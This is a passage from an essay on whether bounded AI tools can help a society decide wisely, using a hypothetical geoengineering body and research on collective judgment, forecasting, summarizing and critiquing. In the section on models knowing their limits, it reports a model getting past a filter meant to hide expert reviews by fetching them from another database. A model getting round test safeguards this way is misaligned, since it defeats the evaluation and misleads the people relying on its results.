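The delegates on one body can all read the same ratings and argue about them. A whole society can't work that way, because each member knows only a tiny part of what they all know together. Yet societies build aircraft, stop epidemics and negotiate treaties. These successes suggest an argument for the third premise, that someone can recombine partial answers without serious loss. People already make decisions that draw on far more knowledge than any one of them has, so such recombination must sometimes be possible. But societies also make terrible decisions, and when they do well, they may be combining knowledge in ways that a tree of isolated workers couldn't copy.

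### Prices, ships and rival research teams

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that no single mind ever holds all the facts an economy depends on. Suppose a source of tin disappears. The price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it or switch to something else. Hardly any of them know why tin has become scarce, and they don't need to. Each manufacturer's decision is close to a self-contained subtask, because a single number, the price, summarizes what happened elsewhere.

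However, Hayek was arguing against central planning. Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as a shipper's knowledge of which vessels are about to sail half-empty. Hayek thought such knowledge could not reach a central board as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in ways that may matter. He wanted to leave decisions to "the man on the spot". In a tree of subquestions, one person at the top receives all the answers, much as a central board receives reports. So his argument supports dividing knowledge but counts against this way of recombining it. If shippers wrote down what they knew, language models could read thousands of their notes without first turning them into statistics, which would weaken Hayek's objection somewhat.

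The body deciding on solar geoengineering can't leave the decision to people in each place, because they all share one climate. It also has no price for later generations' freedom to stop the flights. Global warming shows that prices can leave out harm, since for most of the industrial era the price of coal didn't include its damage to the climate.

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied how US Navy crews navigate near land (*Cognition in the Wild*, 1995). A team of up to ten people works together to produce a single answer, the ship's position, usually every three minutes. Sailors on each side of the ship report the directions of three landmarks, a recorder writes the figures down and repeats them aloud, and a plotter draws the corresponding lines on a chart. The ship is where the lines cross. If the lines form a large triangle instead of nearly meeting at a point, the plotter knows somebody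 has made a mistake.

Hutchins concluded that the team's cognitive abilities differ from those of its members. On one voyage, the ship's gyrocompass failed and the crew had to correct every bearing by hand. Over several dozen bearings, and without anyone planning it, they settled into an efficient way of sharing the arithmetic. This is some evidence against Harth's view that finding a good way to split a problem is about as hard as solving it, although the crew already knew what they had to calculate.

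The crew also share far more knowledge than the workers in a tree do. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier article by Hutchins, notes the importance of overlapping knowledge. Navigators move up through increasingly difficult jobs, according to *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, so the senior ones can supervise work they used to do. A recorder who used to take bearings may notice an impossible figure before anyone plots it.

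In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a scientific community should divide its members among rival approaches to one problem. In an invented example, ten scientists all use the most promising method, which has a 60% chance of success, so each has a 6% chance of getting the credit. If two of them switch to a method with only a 20% chance, and the other eight still have a 58% chance, the chance that at least one method works rises to about 66%. If both methods are equally likely to get there first, the two who switched also raise their own chances of getting the credit to about 7% each. Scientists who seek credit can therefore divide their labour better than scientists who simply choose the method most likely to work.

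But in Kitcher's argument, each group of scientists attempts the whole problem in a different way. That is a reason to give the entire geoengineering file to several different models, not to divide it among them. Copies of one model would probably all choose the same approach.

The copies in an HCH tree have plenty of general understanding and, being copies of one person, share more background than any crew does, as a defender of factored cognition could point out. But they don't share a view of the case. Hayek thought a market works as a whole because its members' limited fields of vision overlap enough for information to pass between them. The recorder on the ship hears every bearing, but a worker on a self-contained subtask cannot notice that her page conflicts with another.

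### The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body with 195 member governments, is the closest existing match for the geoengineering body's tree of questions. It assesses research on climate change and divides the work among three groups of scientists. One covers the physical climate, another covers the effects on people and nature and how they might adapt, and the third covers ways to cut emissions. In the most recent complete assessment, the groups finished their reports in 2021 and 2022. A team that included authors from all three then wrote a synthesis report, published in March 2023.

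The IPCC puts a lot of effort into making the parts fit together, so its authors don't work like strangers who each see only one page. The groups use common scenarios for future emissions, so that a projection of crop losses in one report can rest on a projection of rainfall in another. They also use a common vocabulary for uncertainty, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Outside experts and governments review the drafts, and the group on the physical climate alone received 78,007 comments.

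Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The scientists are in the room and can refuse wording that contradicts the full report. Governments can't easily disown a text they approved this way, but they can remove things from it. In Berlin in 2014, they removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, though the figures stayed in the full report.

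A cautious assessment can also leave out important risks. The 2007 assessment projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. It excluded any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets from this range because it found too little support in the research for an estimate. The summary clearly stated this exclusion, but a coastal planner who used only the range would have underestimated the danger.

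The IPCC is good evidence that people can recombine separate findings about a very large subject. It supports only the weak thesis, because the panel avoids recommending policies and leaves the decision to governments. The panel also had trouble fitting solar geoengineering into its division of labour. The topic involves the physical climate, the effects on people and international politics, so authors from all three groups wrote a joint section on it.

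### When majorities contradict themselves

Governments that have read the same synthesis may still disagree, and combining their judgments raises a logical problem. Suppose the body appoints three panels and agrees to permit deployment if and only if the cooling would prevent more harm than it causes and the body could end the flights safely. The panels vote as follows.

| | Would it prevent more harm than it causes? | Could the body end it safely? | Permit? |
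|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Panel B | Yes | No | No |
| Panel C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of panels can accept two premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them, even when every panel is consistent. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern, now usually called the discursive dilemma, in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) proved that it isn't limited to majority voting.

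Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two independent statements, *P* and *Q*, along with "*P* and *Q*" and its negation. No rule for turning the members' judgments into the group's judgments can meet all of these conditions:

- *Universal domain.* The rule works for every possible combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are rational in the sense given below.
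- *Anonymity.* The result stays the same if members swap their sets of judgments.
- *Systematicity.* The group's verdict on a statement depends only on which members accept that statement, and it depends on them in the same way for every statement.
- *Rationality.* The group's judgments are complete (for each statement, the group accepts either it or its negation), consistent (the group never accepts both) and deductively closed (the group accepts every statement on the list that follows from others it accepts).

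To prove this for three panels, let *P* and *Q* be the two premises. Two panels support *P*, two support *Q*, and two support the claim that *P* and *Q* are not both true. By anonymity and systematicity, the rule must treat these three statements alike. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it must, by completeness, accept "*P* and *Q*", which contradicts its rejection of *P*.

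So a group has to give something up. List and Pettit go through the options.

| What the group gives up | How it can then decide | What this costs |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Members talk until their views line up along a single left-to-right scale, then vote | They may never line up |
| Anonymity | One person or a small committee settles the matter | The other members' judgments may count for nothing |
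| Systematicity | Members vote on the premises and accept whatever follows | The group may adopt a conclusion that most members reject |
| Completeness | The group accepts only what a very large majority supports | Many questions stay open |
| Consistency or deductive closure | The group accepts every majority verdict | Its judgments can't guide action |

A very large majority here means more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members, where *k* is the number of statements, counting each statement and its negation as one. For the three columns of votes above, that is more than two thirds, so all three panels would have to agree. The IPCC's line-by-line consensus is similar and has the same drawback, since the summary omits whatever the governments can't agree on. Giving one person the final say brings back the inconsistency of a single judge, which formulas avoid.

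A tree of subquestions gives up systematicity because it settles the premises first and derives the conclusion from them. Here it would permit deployment. This method can produce a verdict that nobody holds. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that they could bear the loss, so the method would approve the purchase even though all three oppose it.

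Whether this matters depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose each panel is right about each premise 70% of the time, and each judgment is independent of the others. If both premises are true, voting on the premises leads to permission about 61% of the time, and voting on the conclusion about 49%. If only one premise is true, voting on the premises wrongly leads to permission about 17% of the time, and voting on the conclusion about 11%. A body that fears a bad deployment more than a missed opportunity might therefore prefer to have panels vote on the conclusion. It could also collect both kinds of vote and treat any conflict between them as a warning, but then every panel would have to study the whole case.

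The theorem covers only yes-or-no judgments. If the panels reported probabilities instead, the body could average them without contradiction. With panels as certain as those in the table, the averages would be 67% for each premise and 33% for both together. The body would still have to decide separately how probable success must be before it grants permission.

### Why companies divide problems badly

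John Wentworth, who criticized Ought's Relay experiment, thought the best evidence about splitting problems came from ordinary companies. In his experience, anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen employees knows that people split intellectual work badly. He gave the example of a business owner drafting a contract with a lawyer. Only the owner knows what she wants, and she needs the lawyer because she doesn't know the law. Wentworth expected that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually write a much better contract. People have had this problem for centuries and would pay well for a general solution, but he didn't think they had found one.

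Another commenter objected that large companies clearly achieve things that individuals can't. Wentworth answered that a hundred people also have a hundred times as many hours, so the relevant question is whether they can succeed without any one of them doing a very large share of the thinking. He gave production lines and competitive markets as examples of work that does divide well. The contract example shows a real loss, but the loss may not be serious, because a contract can be worse than one written by an expert owner and still contain no large error.

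Wei Dai asked why the troubles of companies should carry over to HCH, where the workers are copies of one person. Economists' theories of why firms exist and why markets waste effort mostly assume that people want different things. Dai argued that most of the inefficiency in those theories would disappear without this assumption. If that is right, copies that share a goal should do much better than employees.

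Wentworth had read some of the same research and drawn a different lesson. He thought the main difficulty was information, especially working out whose contribution had made a difference. He had worked at startups of about twenty people who were basically on the same side, and they still had a lot of trouble coordinating. He argued that a price is useful even among people with a single goal, because it conveys what something costs. He also worried that in a huge tree, workers would pass the most persuasive messages upward whether or not they were true, even if everyone meant well.

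Another participant supported him with a story about a shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates had spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and seeing friends. Then they agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they estimated the risk and paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. Most of the negotiating stopped. The housemates trusted one another to report honestly, so they had mainly lacked a simple way to communicate costs.

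Dai didn't dispute the story, but pointed out that people with different interests also have a reason to misstate their costs, so some worthwhile trades fail. Dai added that detailed, costly work may not matter much in a tree with unlimited free labour. Even so, Dai was fairly sceptical of HCH for this and other reasons, and mainly thought Wentworth was too confident.

The startups and the house are only anecdotes, but they are relevant because they come from groups with little conflict of interest. They suggest that replacing employees with copies would remove some of the trouble but leave much of it. The housemates also had the advantage that, once they had chosen a unit of risk, they could express nearly everything they needed to know about an evening out as one number. The geoengineering body could not use a single number to convey the lawyers' findings about an airfield to a cost analyst.

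### Correct answers that nobody understands

Even a perfect division of labour might give a society answers without understanding. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September 2026, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reported that OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, earlier that week. The medallists wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying and teaching. AI can now produce the solution without the rest of that process, and the medallists feared that large numbers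 of true-or-false verdicts would damage the field.

Some mathematicians rank the two goals differently. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes a range of attitudes, from people who want understanding so that they can solve problems to people who solve problems in order to understand. A body that has to decide about the climate is surely closer to the first group, since it wants understanding mainly to avoid a disaster, and it might lose little if it could get correct answers without understanding.

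Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, defends something like this in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He points out that some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can absorb, and that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they haven't fully understood. People also use satellite navigation without expertise in how it works. Hayek had made a similar point about society as a whole, whose members constantly use rules and symbols they don't understand.

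In Nguyen's examples, however, somebody understands each part. Engineers know how satellite navigation works and when it fails, and different mathematicians have followed different sections of the long proofs. The rules Hayek had in mind had worked for a long time. A first deployment of solar geoengineering has no such history, and if nobody understood an answer, there would be no expert to consult when something changed.

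Suppose the delegates learned from a completely reliable system that a programme would save lives over fifty years. They could act wisely on that answer if nothing it depended on changed. But if one state bought up the airfields ten years later, they wouldn't know whether the answer still held unless they knew why it had been true. They could ask the system again, but only if they realized that the purchase was a reason to ask.

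The mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) similarly argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. The question a non-mathematician asks a mathematician probably isn't the one whose answer would help them most, which is why applied mathematics so often requires close collaboration. If he is right, a society that collects correct answers will get less from them as its understanding declines, because it will ask worse questions.

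Nobody needs to understand everything to prevent this, and Cohn describes human knowledge as a patchwork with enormous gaps. But he also thinks people gain deep understanding only by working through ideas themselves. Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, and later understood the topic much better than if a teacher had told him about it. Delegates who struggled with part of the geoengineering question before reading a tool's answer might likewise learn what else to ask, even if the tool's answer was better than theirs.

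## Summarizing, forecasting, critiquing and choosing the question

Henry Cohn feared that a society that collects answers without understanding them would ask worse questions. The fourth premise is that bounded tools can do every part of wise judgment, including choosing the questions. If it is true, tools could help with Cohn's problem too. Current systems do several parts about as well as skilled people. But each part also requires deciding what matters, and tests of the tools often leave that decision out.

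| Task | What goes in | What comes out | The judgment it conceals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing | One or more long texts | A short text | What the reader can do without |
| Forecasting | A question, a date and a rule for settling it | A probability | Which measurable event stands for what people care about |
| Critiquing | A draft or a plan | A list of objections | Which faults deserve the reader's time |
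| Choosing the question | The situation, and the questions people have asked so far | A question nobody had asked | What the decision is about |

### Summarizing

The better models now write summaries about as correct as those of specialists. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), expert-written summaries of medical research averaged 9.14 for correctness and Claude Sonnet's 9.12. The experts had a larger lead in completeness (8.86 to 8.40) and usefulness (8.14 to 7.34), which depend more on knowing what a reader needs. Neither lead was statistically significant, though the one in usefulness came close (p = 0.057).

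A summary can get every fact right and still overstate the findings. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for summaries that dropped a quantity ("75% of patients improved" becomes "patients improve"), moved a finding from the past tense to the present, or turned it into advice. For medical articles, the odds of such a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries of the same articles. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds compared with simply asking for a summary.

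The newest of these models date from early 2025. The Claude models did not generalize significantly more than the abstracts they summarized, so overgeneralization is avoidable. It would matter a good deal to the body deciding on solar geoengineering. If rainfall decreased in nine of twelve simulations and the summary says that cooling reduces rainfall, the delegates don't learn about the other three simulations, which would have helped them judge how far to trust the nine.

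Summaries of opinion have a similar weakness. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested something close to Anthony Aguirre's hope that an official could "talk to a city". For each of ten questions about technology and public policy, 300 Americans wrote their views, and 18 models summarized them. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions, and the farmers whose rains might fail could easily be such a minority.

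Models do much worse when they have to find the evidence as well as summarize it. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, took about 9,200 questions from the Cochrane reviews, in which experts assess all the studies on a medical question. AI systems searched the web and wrote their own conclusions, while a filter hid the reviews from them. A program then split each conclusion into single facts and computed two scores:

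precision = (share of the system's facts that the review supports) × (1 − share that it contradicts)

recall = share of the experts' facts that the system's conclusion contains

The overall score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only if both are high. The best of the eight systems in the main test scored only 0.337. A second team of experts would probably not score 1, since careful reviewers differ about what to put in a conclusion. But public services such as Google's AI Overview scored just 0.361 to 0.522, even though they could find the experts' published answer.

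No summary is right for every reader. A delegate who fears war needs the summary to mention the airfield lease on page 2,140, but one who fears drought may not. The body can tell the tool who will read the summary and what they have to decide, but then the task is no longer self-contained.

### Forecasting

AI has caught up with skilled people most clearly in forecasting. The ForecastBench test compares AI systems with superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions concern data series such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

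The top system, from Cassi AI, splits forecasting into tasks. It generates subquestions and search queries, then retrieves and filters recent information. Several models make forecasts, and another model analyzes their reasoning and produces the final forecast. This is good evidence for the decomposition thesis within forecasting, although the splitting may explain only part of the system's success. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialized systems.

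The superforecasters in this comparison last made predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the institute has to estimate how they would do now. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a human baseline that stays fixed. Good Judgment has a financial interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also says its estimate grows less reliable with time.

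Another problem is that systems can copy market prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that no entrant had reliably beaten the market price it received with the question. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Parity between those two on these questions may therefore mean that neither adds much to what bettors already know, but the geoengineering body would often have no betting market to consult.

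Tournaments on the forecasting website Metaculus avoid both problems, because bots and professional forecasters answer the same new questions and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. If an event happens, the bot team's score on that question is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

The table gives the averages that *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports for teams of about ten, with a rough translation. Zero means that the two teams did equally well.

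| Season | Bots' average score | How much less probability the bots gave to what happened |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The last two gaps are easily small enough to be due to chance. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer ranking, but people who doubted AI forecasters have begun to change their minds. De Neufville had written that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged them close. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

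All these results concern questions that somebody can eventually settle, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Such questions are hard to write even for specialists, and Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 in its spring tournament. The body would also have to choose which events to ask about. A forecaster can give the chance that monsoon rain in 2040 will be at least 10% below average, but a farmer with a deep well might survive a year that dry, while a farmer without one might lose everything in a milder year.

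Many of the body's questions are also conditional, because they ask what will happen if it permits deployment. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that experts still think the systems are worse than top superforecasters. Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose efforts to cut emissions are equally likely to stall or succeed, and the body would permit deployment in 80% of the cases where they stall and 20% of those where they succeed. Suppose also that permission has no effect on emissions. Efforts will then have stalled in 80% of the futures with permission and 20% of those without, so a correct forecast will make permission look very harmful.

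To separate cause from coincidence, a system can forecast outcomes under many combinations of circumstances and compare those that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which are too many for a human team to forecast but not for a model. Researchers plan to test such forecasts in a strategy game, where, unlike with the climate, they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

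Alexander also notes that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems that year. These are a short list of famous mathematics problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. A world with its first cooling programme might similarly change faster than its past suggests.

### Critiquing

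A critic receives a draft and returns objections. Its value depends on how many of the draft's flaws it finds and how many of its objections are spurious.

Models already do well at the narrowest version of this task, comparing a claim with a trusted text. Jung and colleagues had a small model judge whether the reviews supported each fact, contradicted it or did neither. The model agreed with two experts 69.5% of the time on average, and the experts agreed with each other 69.1% of the time. On the simpler question of whether a conclusion contained a given fact, the figures were 85.4% and 83.2%.

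Listing every fault in a long document is harder, because the critic has to decide how much to report. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) met this problem in a related task, where they gave models the premises of philosophical arguments and asked what followed. Models often listed three to six conclusions when the answer sheet had only one. Without the source text, Claude Opus 4.5 recovered about 80% of the correct conclusions, but only 34% of those it proposed were correct. When models had to find premises instead, telling them how many to look for raised their scores considerably, but nobody can tell a critic in advance how many flaws a plan has.

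Even a low rate of false alarms can take up much of the delegates' time. Suppose the case for permission contains 3,000 statements, 15 of them seriously wrong, and a critic flags 80% of the wrong ones and 3% of the sound ones. It will raise 12 real objections and about 90 spurious ones. Sorting them at ten minutes each would take the delegates 17 hours. If a second critic with independent errors dismisses 90% of the spurious objections and 10% of the real ones, about 11 real and 9 spurious objections remain, which is a very useful list. Two copies of one model would probably share many of their mistakes and do less well. These rates are invented, and a critic's real rates would depend heavily on the subject.

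Finding omissions requires a different kind of critic. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a program that looks for them in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. The program scores each sentence in the patient's record on how likely a clinician would be to include its content, given the whole record, and on whether the summary covers it. A sentence with a high first score and a low second score is a probable omission. Users can raise the limit on the search to catch more omissions, but this leaves more to review.

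The program learned what belongs in a summary from summaries that clinicians had written. The geoengineering body has no such collection for its decision. It could train a critic on earlier environmental assessments, and that critic would probably flag a missing cost estimate or section on consent. It would be less likely to flag the omission of something those assessments had no reason to contain, such as who owns the airfields.

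A critic may also check every step of a plan without examining its aim. It might correct the costs and the legal argument in a fifty-year programme without considering why the programme should last fifty years. Models can sometimes find problems with the task itself, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it reported the faulty test in Vaid's experiments. But an agent could show that the test was faulty because it rejected correct code, whereas a badly chosen aim might not conflict with anything in the file.

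### When nobody points out what matters

Most tests of moral reasoning give a model a short story in which every detail counts. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) argues that the story's writer has already done the hardest part, which is picking out the details that matter. The writer has left out irrelevant details, such as the weather and the furniture, and has used words such as "steal" and "lie" that show what is at stake.

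The researchers ran two experiments with six leading models of the time. In the first, the models and members of the public answered questions about twelve published stories. They had five tasks: listing the morally relevant features, weighting them, explaining why they mattered, reaching a verdict and naming any further information worth having. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs. Four of the six models did significantly better than the public at identifying the relevant features, and no model did significantly worse on any of the five tasks.

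The second experiment used twelve new stories without the loaded language, in which the relevant features stood among irrelevant details. Three models now did significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered, and the other three did about equally well. Kilov and colleagues estimated a strength *s* for each source of answers, setting the public's at zero. The chance that a rater prefers a model's answer to the public's is then

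1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's strength at identifying relevant features fell from 0.14 to −0.35, so its chance of winning a comparison fell from about 53% to 41%. The models had less trouble with the later steps, and none did significantly worse than the public at giving reasons or reaching a clear conclusion.

This fits the suspicion that noticing what matters is harder to delegate than reasoning about it. Still, the drop is moderate, and the design allows other explanations. Kilov and colleagues chose the best of several human answers to each story, and raters may have reacted to style. Professional philosophers did no better than the public in the second experiment, so either expertise does not help with such stories or the raters could not recognize it. All the stories were about dealings between individuals, not public decisions.

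Later models may do much better. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns that an older model's score is weak evidence of how a newer one will do. It cites a test built from real scientific work on which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53%. The more recent research on moral reasoning mostly measures other things. Kierans and colleagues surveyed the available tests and found that almost none measure whether a model can pick out the morally relevant features of a new situation. Their own test of reconstructing arguments is no substitute, since the models often did as well or better without the source text, apparently because they already knew the arguments.

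Another difficulty, described in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. A test could check for this by changing one detail at a time. If the model's list of concerns changes when an airfield is moved from a neutral state to a hostile one, but not when the airfield is renamed, the model is probably responding to the details that matter.

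### Knowing what it does not know

An adviser that cannot tell when a problem is beyond its abilities will not know when to look for a better question. Johnson and colleagues, whose theory of wisdom centres on managing one's own thinking, say that language models can do this only in a rudimentary way. They note that models can sort mathematical problems by the method that solves them and, on easier problems, can tell whether a step went in the right direction. Models also judge fairly unambiguous social situations well. Asking a model "could you be wrong?" can help, since it leads the model to bring up possible errors and biases that it had not mentioned.

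The forecasting results are stronger evidence that AI systems can gauge their own uncertainty. The Metaculus scoring formula heavily penalizes overconfidence. If the professionals give an event a 50% chance, the bots give it 1%, and it happens, the bots lose about 391 points on that question. A team that often made such mistakes could not finish within a point of the professionals. The bots' result is partly due to the method, because taking the median forecast of ten bots removes the most extreme ones.

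This ability applies to questions that somebody has already asked. Knowing how unsure to be about next year's rainfall is different from realizing that rainfall is the wrong thing to ask about. A model can be better at one than the other, even within one short story. In the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash was better than the public at naming information it lacked, but worse at identifying which of the given facts mattered.

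Current models can switch strategies when one fails. When Jung and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, their filter blocked the expert reviews, so the model recalled one review's reference number and fetched that review from another database. This was resourceful, but it defeated the purpose of the test. A wise adviser has to find other approaches and also recognize which ones serve the purpose of the task.

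### The question people should have asked

Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley proposed building this ability into tools for governments. Their essay was a runner-up in the competition on automating wisdom, and AI Impacts summarizes its main recommendation as systems that answer the questions people should have asked, as well as the ones they did ask. Organizations that advise governments, such as RAND, would first use AI to summarize and clarify what human experts think. Later versions would guide and reframe the experts' conversations. Eventually the AI might carry out most of the expert conversation behind a decision.

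One of the judges, Linh Chi Nguyen, thought the subject was very important, but that the ideas were not very novel or concrete enough to make such systems much easier to build. The missing detail is how a system would recognize a question that people should have asked.

Decision theory partly explains how to choose a question. A question is worth asking if its answer could change the decision, and its value is the expected improvement. In the earlier model of the cooling programme, 1 °C of cooling is worth 0.70 if the chance of a sudden stop is 10% and −0.50 if it is 50%. Cooling of 0.5 °C is worth 0.40 and 0.00 in the same two cases, and refusing is worth zero in both. If the delegates think the two chances equally likely, 1 °C is worth 0.10 on average and 0.5 °C is worth 0.20, so they choose the smaller programme. If they first ask who can stop the flights, and the answer tells them which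 chance is right, they can choose 1 °C when it is 10% and refuse when it is 50%. That raises the average to 0.35, so the question is worth 0.15. A more exact estimate of the aircraft's fuel use is worth nothing because it would not change the choice.

A bounded tool could do this calculation for thousands of questions and rank them. But somebody had already thought of a sudden stop and included its probability in the model. The calculation can show that a neglected question is important, but it cannot add a consideration that the model lacks.

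A language model can suggest candidate questions, because its training text describes many decisions that went wrong. There is little evidence on how well it chooses among them. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that no benchmark measures deciding what to forecast. In the firm's own trials, AI systems assumed data that did not exist, wrote ambiguous rules for settling questions and missed the political context that would make a question useful. The firm gives no figures, and its business depends on human forecasters being better than AI at some part of the work. Still, a buyer could easily check for these faults.

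Gabriel Recchia, whose essay won a top prize in the same competition, suggested training such skills directly. He proposed collections of examples for detecting errors, splitting tasks, recognizing when small mistakes add up and identifying misleading statements. The examples would come from many fields, so that researchers could test whether a skill learned in one carries over to another. The work does not need a large budget or access to a laboratory's unreleased models.

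Nguyen found the proposal promising but objected that it did not examine whether more training data would improve wisdom. She also thought success would depend mostly on the content of the examples, and the essay offered only preliminary ideas about that. Recchia added more ideas in the final version. Another judge, the philosopher Bradford Saad, liked the proposal partly because philosophers could start on it right away.

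To build examples for choosing questions, a researcher could collect the papers that decision-makers had before a failure, along with the question that a later inquiry found they should have asked. The 2007 climate assessment, whose range for sea-level rise left out faster ice flow, could supply one example. A model would have to produce the missing question from the earlier papers alone. Researchers would need obscure or recent cases, since a model trained on accounts of the failure could reproduce the answer from them.

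Such training would probably work best for omissions that recur. Plans often lack a way to stop or ignore people who have no say in them, and a tool that reliably checked for both would have flagged the farmers and the problem of ending the flights. Such a tool would prevent some large errors even if it produced no original ideas. But the examples could include only omissions that somebody eventually noticed. They would also teach the model which questions proved important after failures, not which of a hundred reasonable questions a busy committee should consider beforehand.

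### What the limits would still limit

A tool that reads the file, lists ten missing questions and stops is bounded in most respects, since it sends no messages and makes no plans, but its scope is hard to limit. If the body tells it to consider only the climate science, it cannot discover that the important question is about an airfield, and letting it consider anything removes the limit on scope. The tool also needs to see nearly the whole case, so it can't be one of the isolated workers in a tree.

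The remaining limits still help guard against a system that might act on its own, but they do little to reduce its influence. In the earlier scoring example, dividing extreme heat into deaths and lost harvests changed the verdict from refusal to permission without changing any facts. A tool that chooses the questions makes such divisions all the time. If it has 200 candidate questions and the delegates have time for ten, its selection could decide the outcome even if every answer they receive is correct.

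This becomes more serious the further the body goes along the path that Acharya and Gertz-Billingsley describe. While human experts hold the conversation, they can reject a strange question or add one of their own. Once the AI produces most of the conversation, the delegates have little else to compare the questions with. If the AI also pursues the questions itself, it is close to being an agent.

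The body could keep some control by asking the tools only for a list of questions. Several different models could propose questions, each with a sentence on how its answer might change the decision, and the delegates could choose which to pursue. They could also have the tools publish the questions that did not make the list, so that a farmers' union or a rival government could object to an omission.

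## Whether wisdom requires autonomy

A tool that lists missing questions and then stops leaves people to pursue them. Some writers doubt that such an arrangement can ever work very well, because they think good judgment requires autonomy, and a bounded tool has little of it. The word covers at least three different things:

- *Self-directed inquiry* means deciding what to find out next in light of what one has found so far.
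- *A stake* means having ends of one's own, and standing to gain or lose by the outcome.
- *Unapproved action* means changing things in the world without asking permission for each step.

Directing one's own inquiry, acting without approval and having a stake in the outcome can each occur without the others, so an argument that wisdom requires one of them doesn't show that it requires the rest. A historian directs her own inquiry but can't change the events she studies. An airbag acts without approval but doesn't inquire into anything. A farmer who may face a drought has a great deal at stake even if nobody lets her see the relevant records.

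### The 2012 exchange about tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, started the best-known debate on the subject by criticizing the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute worried about AI that pursues goals. In a passage reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky replied that ordinary software doesn't pursue goals. For example, Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore.

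In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. A tool then explains the result to its user, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can nearly always separate the two steps, so Karnofsky expected that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would work as a tool by default.

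Some people objected that a program needs data to score its options, and that gathering data is a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that a tool takes its data as fixed. If more data would help, the tool can report what people should collect and why. People could later stop reviewing the kinds of request that had proved safe.

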